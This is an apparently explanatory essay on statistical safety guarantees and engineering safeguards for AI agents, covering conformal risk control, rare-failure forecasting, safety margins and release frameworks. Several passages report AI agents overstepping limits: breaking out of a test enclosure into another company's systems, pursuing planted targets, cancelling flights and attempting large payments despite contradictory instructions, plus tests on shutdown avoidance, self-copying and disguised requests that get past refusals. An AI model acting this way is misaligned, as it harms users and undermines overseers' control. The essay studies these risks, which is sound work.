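Policy A had 10 injuries in 10,000 treatments, so its injury rate could be as high as 0.17 per cent. At 1,000 units per injury, the risk could be as high as 1.7 units per treatment for A and 14.9 for B.

The 95 per cent means that if many hospitals calculated limits this way, at most 5 per cent of the limits would be below the true rate. It does not mean that policy B's true rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 1.49 per cent. The hospital would need a prior to calculate that probability.

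A low limit takes a lot of testing:

| Injury rate to rule out | Treatments needed with no injuries | Treatments needed with one injury |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

A hospital that gives 1,000 treatments a year could test for a rate of 0.1 per cent in three years, but would need 3,000 years to test for a rate of one in a million.

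Good policies often fail such a test. A policy that injures 1 patient in 2,000, half the permitted rate of 0.1 per cent, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 treatments without an injury. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need an injury rate of about 1 in 58,000.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

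That is the best case, since even a very good fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe.

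Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. The upper limit for a count of 3 is about 7.8, still less than a seventh of the human figure. Waymo needed far fewer miles than the billions Kalra and Paddock called for, because serious injuries are more common than deaths and a 95 per cent difference is much easier to detect than a 20 per cent one.

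Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it does not report them separately. It has driven close to 275 million miles, but that is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, it would need about 435 million. The national death rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes freeways, while Waymo's crash figures cover only surface streets.

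These are Waymo's own figures, although other researchers can check them against the crash reports it files with the American road safety regulator. The figures also combine every version of the software, so if Waymo released a worse version tomorrow, the average over 271 million miles would hardly change for months. Waymo relies on a separate assessment before each release, and uses the crash figures to check afterwards whether that assessment works.

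*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Nobody would build one without many precautions, so its author prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. This is more realistic, but the result then depends on the quality of the earlier evidence. The author still finds the simple calculation useful for exposing claims based on far too little driving.

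### Algorithms that can refuse to give an answer

A designer can also build a statistical limit into the learning algorithm. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposes a framework for designing such algorithms, which it calls Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user specifies what counts as undesirable behaviour. In an example from UMass Amherst, where Thomas works, the user specifies dangerously low blood sugar for a diabetes treatment.

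The user writes a function *g* that is above 0 when a model's behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses a probability *δ*. If *a(D)* is the model that the algorithm returns from the data *D*, the algorithm must satisfy

$$P\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the data at random into two sets.
2. Use one set to find a promising candidate.
3. Use the other set to calculate an upper limit on *g* for that candidate, with confidence 1 − *δ*.
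4. Return the candidate if the limit is no higher than 0. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable.

Suppose the hospital sets a maximum injury rate of 0.1 per cent with *δ* = 0.05, and tests the candidate on 4,000 treatments. If nobody is injured, the upper limit is 0.075 per cent and the algorithm returns the policy. If one patient is injured, the upper limit is about 0.12 per cent and it returns no solution. If the data come from doctors' own decisions instead, the designer has to estimate how those patients would have fared under the candidate, which usually raises the upper limit.

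The guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole, not to each policy that passes. Suppose every candidate policy had a true injury rate of 0.12 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent of hospitals would see 4,000 treatments without an injury and install a policy, well within the 5 per cent allowed. But every policy they installed would have an injury rate above the maximum.

In one experiment described by UMass Amherst, the researchers used data from 43,303 students to predict grades, and compared three standard algorithms' average errors for men with those for women. Thomas and colleagues report that, in their experiments, the algorithms they built with the framework avoided the undesirable behaviour that standard algorithms caused.

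The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. An earlier preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), says that strict Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical. It recommends "quasi-Seldonian" versions, which keep the probability of undesirable behaviour only approximately below *δ*. Approximations can fail badly for rare injuries. A common one estimates uncertainty from how much the results vary, so it would give Policy B an upper limit of 0, because Policy B's 200 results don't vary at all.

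### Choosing the best of several policies

The 1.49 per cent limit is valid for a policy that the hospital chose before testing. Suppose instead that a manufacturer tests 20 policies on 200 patients each, and each policy injures 1.5 per cent of patients. Any one of them has only a 4.9 per cent chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean record is

$$1-(1-0.985^{200})^{20}\approx 0.63$$

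If the manufacturer picks a policy with a clean record and claims that its injury rate is below 1.49 per cent, the claim will be false. The manufacturer will be able to make this false claim 63 per cent of the time, although the method is supposed to fail at most 5 per cent. Testing one policy repeatedly causes the same problem, because a manufacturer who restarts the count after every injury will eventually get 2,995 clean treatments in a row, however dangerous the policy is.

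One solution is to test the chosen policy again on new patients, as a Seldonian algorithm does with its second set of data. Each new set is good for only one test. If the policy fails and the designer keeps adjusting it until it passes on the same data, it may pass only by luck, because she is again choosing the best of several attempts.

Another solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 per cent among the policies. Each of the 20 then gets 0.25 per cent, and the limit for a clean record of 200 treatments rises from 1.49 to 2.95 per cent. The manufacturer can now choose any policy and its limit will still be valid.

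Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this idea into a general method for adjusting a model after training. The designer has a list of possible settings, a maximum risk *α* and a permitted probability of error *δ*:

1. For each setting, assume that its risk is above *α*.
2. Calculate a *p*-value from the test data. For injuries, this is the probability of seeing so few if the rate were exactly *α*.
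3. Use a correction for multiple tests to decide which *p*-values are low enough to reject the assumption.
4. Choose any setting that passes. If none does, use none of them.

The probability that even one dangerous setting passes is at most *δ*, so the designer can use the same data to choose the passing setting that relieves the most pain.

Suppose the hospital wants an injury rate of at most 0.2 per cent, with *δ* = 0.05. It tests five settings, each of which gives a fixed share of the dose that the policy recommends:

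| Share of dose | Injuries in 4,000 treatments | *p*-value | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.0003 | Pass | Pass |
| 70% | 1 | 0.003 | Pass | Pass |
| 80% | 2 | 0.014 | Fail | Pass |
| 90% | 3 | 0.042 | Fail | Pass |
| 100% | 6 | 0.31 | Fail | Fail |

With Bonferroni, each *p*-value has to be at most 0.01, so the highest dose that passes is 70 per cent. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the lowest dose, which is the most likely to be safe, and stops at the first *p*-value above 0.05, which allows 90 per cent of the dose. Fixed-sequence testing needs no further correction because the hospital can make a mistake only if the first dangerous setting in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. But the hospital has to fix the order before it sees the results.

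### A limit on the average loss

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for limiting the expected loss in the next case. The method requires a setting, *λ*, and increasing *λ* must make the system more cautious and never raise the loss. The loss must also have a maximum, *B*. For the pump, *λ* could be the percentage cut from the recommended dose, and the loss could be 1 if an overdose seriously injures the patient and 0 otherwise.

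1. Work out the loss *L*ᵢ(*λ*) in each of *n* past cases at every setting.
2. For each setting, add up the losses, then add *B* for the next case, whose loss nobody knows yet.
3. Divide by *n* + 1, and choose the smallest *λ* for which the result is no higher than the limit *α*.

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\cdots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The method works because the next case is exchangeable with the *n* past ones, so it is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 cases. Its expected loss is therefore the average of their losses. The designer doesn't know the next case's loss, so she uses the largest possible loss in its place when she calculates the average.

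With 200 cases without a loss and a maximum of 1, the formula gives

$$\frac{0+1}{201}\approx 0.50\%$$

This is a third of policy B's 1.49 per cent, although both figures come from 200 clean results. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected value in conformal risk control is an average over both the past data and the next case. The 1.49 per cent is instead an upper limit on one particular policy's injury rate, and a limit calculated this way falls below the true rate for at most 5 per cent of test sets.

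Suppose many hospitals buy a pump with only two settings, full dose and no drug, and the full dose injures 1.49 per cent of patients. Each hospital sets *α* at 0.5 per cent and runs 200 tests. About 5 per cent of hospitals see no injuries in their tests, so they use the full dose. The rest see at least one injury, switch to no drug and cause no overdoses. The average injury rate across all hospitals is 0.05 × 1.49 = 0.07 per cent, well below *α*. But patients at the hospitals that use the full dose still face a rate of 1.49 per cent, so a hospital that wants a limit for its own pump should use that figure.

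An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows the same difference. They adjusted a model that marks growths in images of the gut so that it would miss at most 10 per cent of each growth on average. They tested this on 1,000 random divisions of the data, each with 1,000 images for adjustment and 781 for testing. The model missed an average of 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across the divisions. If the results followed a bell curve, it missed more than 10 per cent in about 45 per cent of the divisions. Some of this variation comes from the limited number of test images.

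The method can fail completely if caution sometimes increases the loss. A lower dose prevents overdoses but may leave a patient in dangerous pain, so the pump's total harm could first fall and then rise as *λ* increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to its maximum. They suggest replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but is useful only if the loss nearly always falls as *λ* increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies instead on stability, which roughly means that adding one case barely changes the chosen setting.

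Designers can also combine the methods. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for summaries of medical documents, uses conformal risk control to limit invented statements, which depend on one setting. It uses fixed-sequence testing to limit omissions because they depend on two settings.

### When past cases are a poor guide

The binomial limit and Learn then Test require independent cases from the same distribution. Conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Distribution shift violates both requirements.

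Policy C seriously injured 2 patients in 20,000 tests, so the upper limit on its rate of serious injury is about 0.03 per cent. But none of the test patients had kidney failure. If the policy injures a fifth of the ward's patients with kidney failure, as in the earlier example, the true rate on the ward is 0.41 per cent, 13 times the limit.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable. In general, a designer can correct for a known shift by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. This would help if the tests had included a few patients with kidney failure, but they included none. Robust optimisation has the same problem when its ambiguity set contains only reweightings of recorded cases.

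An agent's own actions can also change later cases. If a pump works well, doctors may start to use it on sicker patients, and nurses may check the readings less often. The next patient's case then differs from the first 200 because of how the pump treated those patients. An agent that keeps learning has a new policy after every update, so the old test results apply to a policy it no longer uses.

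Independence can fail even when conditions stay the same. Suppose, as before, that all the pumps share a software fault with some chance of appearing each year. A year with 3,000 clean treatments is only one observation of whether the fault appears, so the upper limit on its yearly chance is still 95 per cent. Counting the treatments as 3,000 independent observations would seem to rule out an injury rate of 0.1 per cent.

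### Guarantees for language-model agents

An agent based on a language model can press buttons, send messages and run other programs. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. The method limits the harmful share of the actions the agent carries out to a level the user sets.

Small risks add up over repeated actions, so limiting the risk of each action can still allow a lot of harm over a whole task. Some actions are harmful only in combination, such as reading a private file and then sending an email. *G-CARB* (2026) proposes a conformal risk budget for this kind of harm.

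An average over all actions can also hide a dangerous type of action. Suppose an agent makes 990 searches and 10 payments, and 5 of the payments go to the wrong person. Only 0.5 per cent of its actions are harmful, but half of its payments are. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore controls the risk of language models' calls to other programs separately by role. However, each separate limit needs its own data. Even if no losses occur, conformal risk control needs at least 199 cases for a limit of 0.5 per cent, because the formula can't give less than 1/(*n* + 1). *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) investigates such limits for structured text.

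*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a Seldonian method for training the language model itself. The method uses one set of prompts to choose a candidate model and a second set to calculate an upper limit on its unsafe behaviour. The limit applies to new prompts only if they resemble those in the second set.

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) address a model that keeps learning after deployment. They object that ordinary conformal methods need exchangeable data, and that methods designed for a changing stream of cases limit only the long-run average. They want a limit that holds at every moment for the cases in which the model acts.

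Their method accumulates evidence in a way that resembles betting. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets after each treatment against the claim that the injury rate is at least 0.1 per cent, at odds that are fair if the rate is exactly 0.1 per cent. If the claim is true, she can't expect to make money, and the chance that she ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5 per cent. If she reaches 20 dollars, the hospital can reject the claim.

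A gambler who bets everything each time needs 2,995 clean treatments, the same as in the simple test, but a single injury leaves her with nothing. If she always bets half her money, she needs 5,987 clean treatments. Each injury halves her money, and it takes about 1,385 clean treatments to win it back. The advantage of the betting test is that the 5 per cent error limit holds whenever she stops, so the hospital can check the results daily without invalidating them.

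This works for an agent whose later cases depend on its earlier actions. But in the simplified version, 20 dollars shows only that the injury rate was at or below the limit at least some of the time. If an agent was safe for a year and then became dangerous, the gambler's earlier winnings would not be evidence about its current injury rate.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to test

A language model may answer billions of questions, so even one harmful answer in a million can matter, and ruling out that rate takes about 3 million tests without a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from a much smaller sample. They use the probability that a given question gets a harmful answer, which they call the question's elicitation probability. A question that the model refuses in one test might still get a harmful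 answer once in 10,000 attempts.

If every question had an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, a test with 1,000 answers would probably find nothing, but 100,000 answers in real use would almost certainly include a harmful one. In practice, a few questions are much more dangerous than the rest, so Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst ones will be:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each question in a small sample, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or by asking the question many times.
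2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of questions above it.
4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the highest values in large samples. It implies that −log *p* for the worst question shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast is then 2.67 for 10,000 questions and 1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2 and 1.7 per cent.

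Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both without safety training. In most of these tests they measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because this takes little computation.

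They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Forecast | Average error, extreme values | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
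| Chance of at least one harmful answer (sample of 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means being wrong by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the geometric mean error of the other 28 per cent must have been a factor of more than 3,000. Forecasts improved with larger samples, and when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

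A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Forecasts from the extreme-value method were too low 34 per cent of the time, and those from the bell curve 72 per cent. A binomial upper limit with 95 per cent confidence would be too low at most 5 per cent of the time, if its assumptions held.

The researchers also ran a more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole answers and looking for a keyword from the dangerous instructions. The average error for the worst request was 0.17, much smaller than before, but they included only substances for which no request in a sample of 100 had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more. Forecasts of whether the worst request would exceed 0.5 were correct 75 per cent of the time.

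Another experiment tested forecasts of actions that the developer would not want. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example to make it a medical or sales assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts' average error was 0.06, but it rose to 0.19 when no instructions in the sample had made the unwanted answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The researchers warn that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

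The forecasts reached at most a thousand times the sample size, far short of the billions of questions in real use. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they couldn't check this, and their method gives no range of uncertainty around a forecast. Their tests also drew the sample and the later requests from the same distribution, whereas real attackers change their requests when the old ones fail. The ten highest scores contain no information about a new kind of request that resembles nothing in the sample.

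## Building margins, refusal and fallback into an agent

Test results can't show how an agent will handle a kind of case that the tests left out, so engineers also add protection that should work even if their estimates are wrong. Möller and Hansson sorted such protection into four categories, and Varshney and Alemzadeh looked for an equivalent of each in machine learning:

| Strategy | Traditional example | Equivalent in machine learning |
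|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can read, and features that cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A bridge that can bear twice its heaviest load | Limits on worst-case regret and on differences between groups |
| Safe fail | A handle that stops the train if the driver lets go | Handing difficult cases to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and warning signs | Open data, clearer software and simulated faults |

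### Inherently safe design

The recommended first step in safety engineering is to remove a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, Hansson writes that engineers prefer using fireproof materials to keeping flammable ones at a low temperature. Removing a hazard cuts the risk from it to zero, so uncertainty about that risk no longer matters. An infusion pump's reservoir could hold less than a lethal dose of the drug, so that a single filling could not kill a patient whatever the policy did.

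Varshney and Alemzadeh's versions are weaker. In a model that people can read, a designer can delete a rule that reflects a quirk in the data, as the IBM team did, but only if she recognises the quirk. Varshney and Alemzadeh don't think explaining a complex model after training makes it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. They also recommend leaving out features that do not cause the outcome, since those features may stop predicting it when conditions change.

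These methods reduce epistemic uncertainty but can increase the measured risk. Suppose the doctors in the pump's records gave lower doses at night because fewer nurses were on duty. A policy that uses the time of day injures 1 patient in 1,000 on wards with the same staffing, but 5 in 1,000 elsewhere. A policy that ignores it injures 1.2 in 1,000 everywhere. If *s* is the probability that the new ward has different staffing, the policy that ignores the time of day is safer when

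$$1 + 4s > 1.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s > 0.05$$

However, it would look worse in any test on the old records.

Varshney and Alemzadeh knew of no self-driving car that used a readable model. Agents based on language models have billions of parameters, which nobody can read as a list of rules. Their designers can instead limit what the agents can access. Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one possible argument that a model will not cause severe harm by itself is that it "lacks access to output channels" through which it could do damage.

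Restricting a capable agent to an isolated computer system only encloses the hazard, which Hansson considers worse than removing it. Enclosures can also fail, as when agents taking a cybersecurity test in 2026 broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

### Safety factors and unknown tails

A safety factor is the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the load it is expected to bear. A safety margin is the difference between the two, such as the minimum distance between aircraft. Hansson traces numerical safety factors to the second half of the 19th century, when the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension.

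In theory, an engineer could calculate the probability of failure and build just strongly enough to keep it low. Hansson explains that there are often too few data on materials to tell a gamma distribution from a lognormal one. Both are lopsided bell curves, and they differ mainly in the tail. Loads can pose the same problem. Suppose the heaviest load on a bridge each year averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 20:

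| Load | Probability of exceeding it, gamma | Probability of exceeding it, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 120 tonnes | 15.7% | 15.4% |
| 200 tonnes | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 250 tonnes | 1 in 43 million | 1 in 870,000 |

The distributions are nearly the same for ordinary years, for which the engineer has data. But at 250 tonnes, one probability is about 50 times the other, and she would need thousands of years of records to find out which is right.

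Safety factors also protect against mistakes in the theory, unknown failure modes and human error, which Hansson points out are hard to express as probabilities. A factor of 2 reduces the risk from foreseeable variation. It doesn't reduce the engineer's ignorance, but it prevents that ignorance from causing harm as long as her errors are smaller than the margin.

The pump's designer could halve every dose. Over a long infusion, a drug's level in the blood is roughly proportional to the dose rate divided by the speed at which the body clears the drug. Halving the dose would therefore protect a patient who clears the drug at half the usual speed, even if nobody had thought of kidney failure. It would not be enough for a patient who clears the drug at a quarter of the usual speed, and patients who clear it normally would get less pain relief.

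Varshney and Alemzadeh's main equivalent of a safety margin is minimax regret, which protects only against the conditions in a chosen set. Halving a dose, by contrast, also gives some protection against conditions nobody has listed.

### Margins in decisions to release a model

The EU has applied the idea of a reserve to decisions about releasing AI models. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

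Under Measure 4.1 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced on a Future of Life Institute page, a company normally defines measurable tiers for each serious risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's present level. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". For example, the model may improve after the assessment, testers may have missed some of what it can do, or users may get around its safeguards.

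Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 per cent or more on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Better testing methods have later raised such scores by up to 15 points. The company could therefore lower its threshold to 45 per cent. The Code supports this reasoning, since it mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

But the Code sets no minimum margin, and the company chooses both the tier and the margin. An engineer can check a safety factor by breaking samples of steel, but nobody can say how much a 15-point margin reduces the probability of a disaster, because nobody knows how that probability depends on the score.

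The company must at least report its margins to the EU's AI Office, explain why it chose them, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter as a whole far stricter than current industry practice.

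### When a company cannot rule out a danger

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model at the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find ways to draw out abilities the tests missed. A model that scores just below a threshold may therefore already be above it.

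In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to the *ChatGPT agent system card*. The *GPT-5* system card gives the same reason for treating GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time because it could not rule that level out, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex system card*.

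The most serious case was Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

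Under this approach, the company assumes that a model is dangerous until the evidence rules that out. A designer who uses Learn then Test makes the same assumption about every setting. For Astra, caution proved justified within 25 days, but one case doesn't show how often caution will be justified.

OpenAI has not always left the same margin. According to the *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max system card*, that model did not reach High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI expected its models to do so "in the near future". The framework does not include precautionary classification in its examples of what reviewers can decide, so OpenAI seems to have used its own judgement about when to apply one.

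*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the classification of ChatGPT agent as a model for other developers. A review called *ChatGPT Agent* objects that OpenAI's standard for High security is vague, and that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". This objection matters because a precautionary classification protects people only if the safeguards that come with it work.

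### When an agent should hand over

A device with a safe-fail mechanism stays safe when it stops working normally. For example, a fuse melts before a wire can overheat. Varshney and Alemzadeh's equivalent for machine learning is the reject option, in which a model declines to answer and a person takes over. This reduces risk if the person does better than the model on the rejected cases. It also limits the harm from epistemic uncertainty, but only if the agent hands over the cases where that uncertainty is greatest.

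Suppose a serious injury costs 1,000 units and handing a patient to a clinician costs 2, including any harm the clinician does. If the agent's dose would injure the patient with probability *p*, the expected cost of acting is 1,000*p*. The agent should act only if

$$1{,}000\,p < 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{2}{1{,}000} = 0.2\%$$

More generally, the threshold is the loss from handing over divided by the loss from the injury. If the clinicians were so busy that each handover caused a loss of 20 units, the threshold would rise to 2 per cent.

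Suppose the injury probability is 0.05 per cent for nine patients in ten and 1 per cent for the tenth. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 units if the agent treats everyone and 2 units if the clinician does. It falls to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 units if the agent hands only the higher-risk patients to the clinician.

The calculation assumes that the agent's estimates are correct. If it estimates a 0.1 per cent probability of injury for a patient with kidney failure when the true probability is 20 per cent, it will act at an expected cost of 200 units instead of 2. A more cautious agent could use an upper limit on the probability instead of its best estimate. It would need about 1,500 injury-free treatments of similar patients to bring that limit below 0.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

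### Confidence far from the data

A classifier's decision boundary is where it switches from one answer to another. Many classifiers are least confident near the boundary and more confident further away. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that this pattern is reasonable where there are many training cases, because the boundary then runs through the region where the two kinds of case overlap. Where there are no training cases, the boundary depends on the type of model the designer chose, so distance from it gives very little reason for confidence.

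The reject rule can then give the wrong result. In the pump's records of patients weighing 50 to 100 kilograms, a given dose might injure lighter patients more often. A simple model fitted to these records might estimate an injury probability of 2 per cent at 50 kilograms, halving with every additional 20 kilograms. It would give 0.35 per cent at 100 kilograms and 0.01 per cent at 200. With a threshold of 0.2 per cent, the agent would hand over every patient between 50 and 100 kilograms and treat only those above about 116 kilograms, for whom it has no data. If very heavy patients often have breathing problems that make the drug dangerous, the agent would treat the patients it is most likely to harm.

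For a patient with a rare combination of features, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend always asking a person, however confident the model is. The designer then needs a separate measure of how unusual the patient is, such as distance from the training data.

This takes time, so it would work for a loan application but not for a machine that must react within milliseconds. Such a machine needs an automatic way to stop "in a reasonable manner", as Varshney and Alemzadeh put it. What is reasonable depends on the situation. A pump can often stop and sound an alarm, but a car on a motorway should not simply brake.

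### Tests of language-model agents

An agent based on a language model can refuse a task or ask for clarification in ordinary words. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 17 models do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, one task is fine to carry out, and the other differs by a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, contradictory evidence or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0.

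The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 per cent. On average, the models were right on 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out, but on only 59.1 per cent of those they should have declined.

Under the reject rule, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. Liu and colleagues found no sign of this. The models correctly declined 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email, and 61.8 per cent of tasks that only involved providing information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three tried to transfer 5 million dollars, and the payments failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

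In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of failures happened after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent, so a lack of information does not explain most of these failures.

The score gives equal weight to failing to carry out a task and failing to decline one, but a hospital would not. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 9.5 per cent of the tasks it should have carried out and 34.6 per cent of those it should have declined. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 23.5 and 21 per cent. Suppose we assign a loss of 2 to each failure to carry out a task and 1,000 to each failure to decline. Opus 4.7 would then have the lower expected loss if more than about 1 in 500 tasks should be declined. This comparison is rough because in 17.8 per cent of the tasks that called for declining, the agents took no harmful action and failed only because they didn't explain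 that there was a problem.

Models for robots are no better at abstaining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that plan robots' actions and found a highest abstention rate of 39 per cent. More reasoning effort made the GPT-5.4 models abstain less often. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), the best model recognised only 43 per cent of the questions it should not have answered, far fewer than people did.

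Liu and colleagues tested models available by about May 2026, so their results do not cover Astra. OpenAI uses separate classifiers to check Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised, rather than relying on Astra to stop by itself. OpenAI warns that the classifiers will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

### Audits, open data and simulated faults

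Procedural safeguards are measures outside the agent's core design. They mostly reduce uncertainty by revealing unknown faults, and they reduce risk only if someone then fixes those faults.

Varshney and Alemzadeh note that many people who use machine learning are not specialists and can cause harm by choosing the wrong training data or testing a model badly. They suggest designing the software to guide and warn these users. They also recommend publishing data, because outsiders can't judge a model from its code alone when its behaviour depends on the data too. But companies often treat data as their main asset, and a hospital can't freely publish its patients' records.

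Independent testing is an alternative when the data must stay private. The EU's Code requires companies to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safety measures. A model is exempt if it is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe. Companies may not punish evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

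For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose simulating rare faults, such as noisy sensors or a wrong command from an inexperienced surgeon. The results can show where the robot needs a fallback, such as finishing the operation by hand. The pump's designer could do the same by feeding the agent a blood pressure reading stuck at one value.

OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very difficult security tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding system. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. Astra might still behave badly in a way nobody has thought to simulate.

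Because any safeguard can fail, engineers often use several. Hansson gives the example of Sweden's plan to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. If the copper fails for an unknown reason, the clay should still contain the waste.

Using several barriers works best if they fail independently. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, which leaves 8.5 per cent. Suppose a separate filter catches 90 per cent of such requests. If the two failed independently, only 0.85 per cent would get past both, but as many as 8.5 per cent could if the same disguises fooled both.

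### Learning without trying anything dangerous

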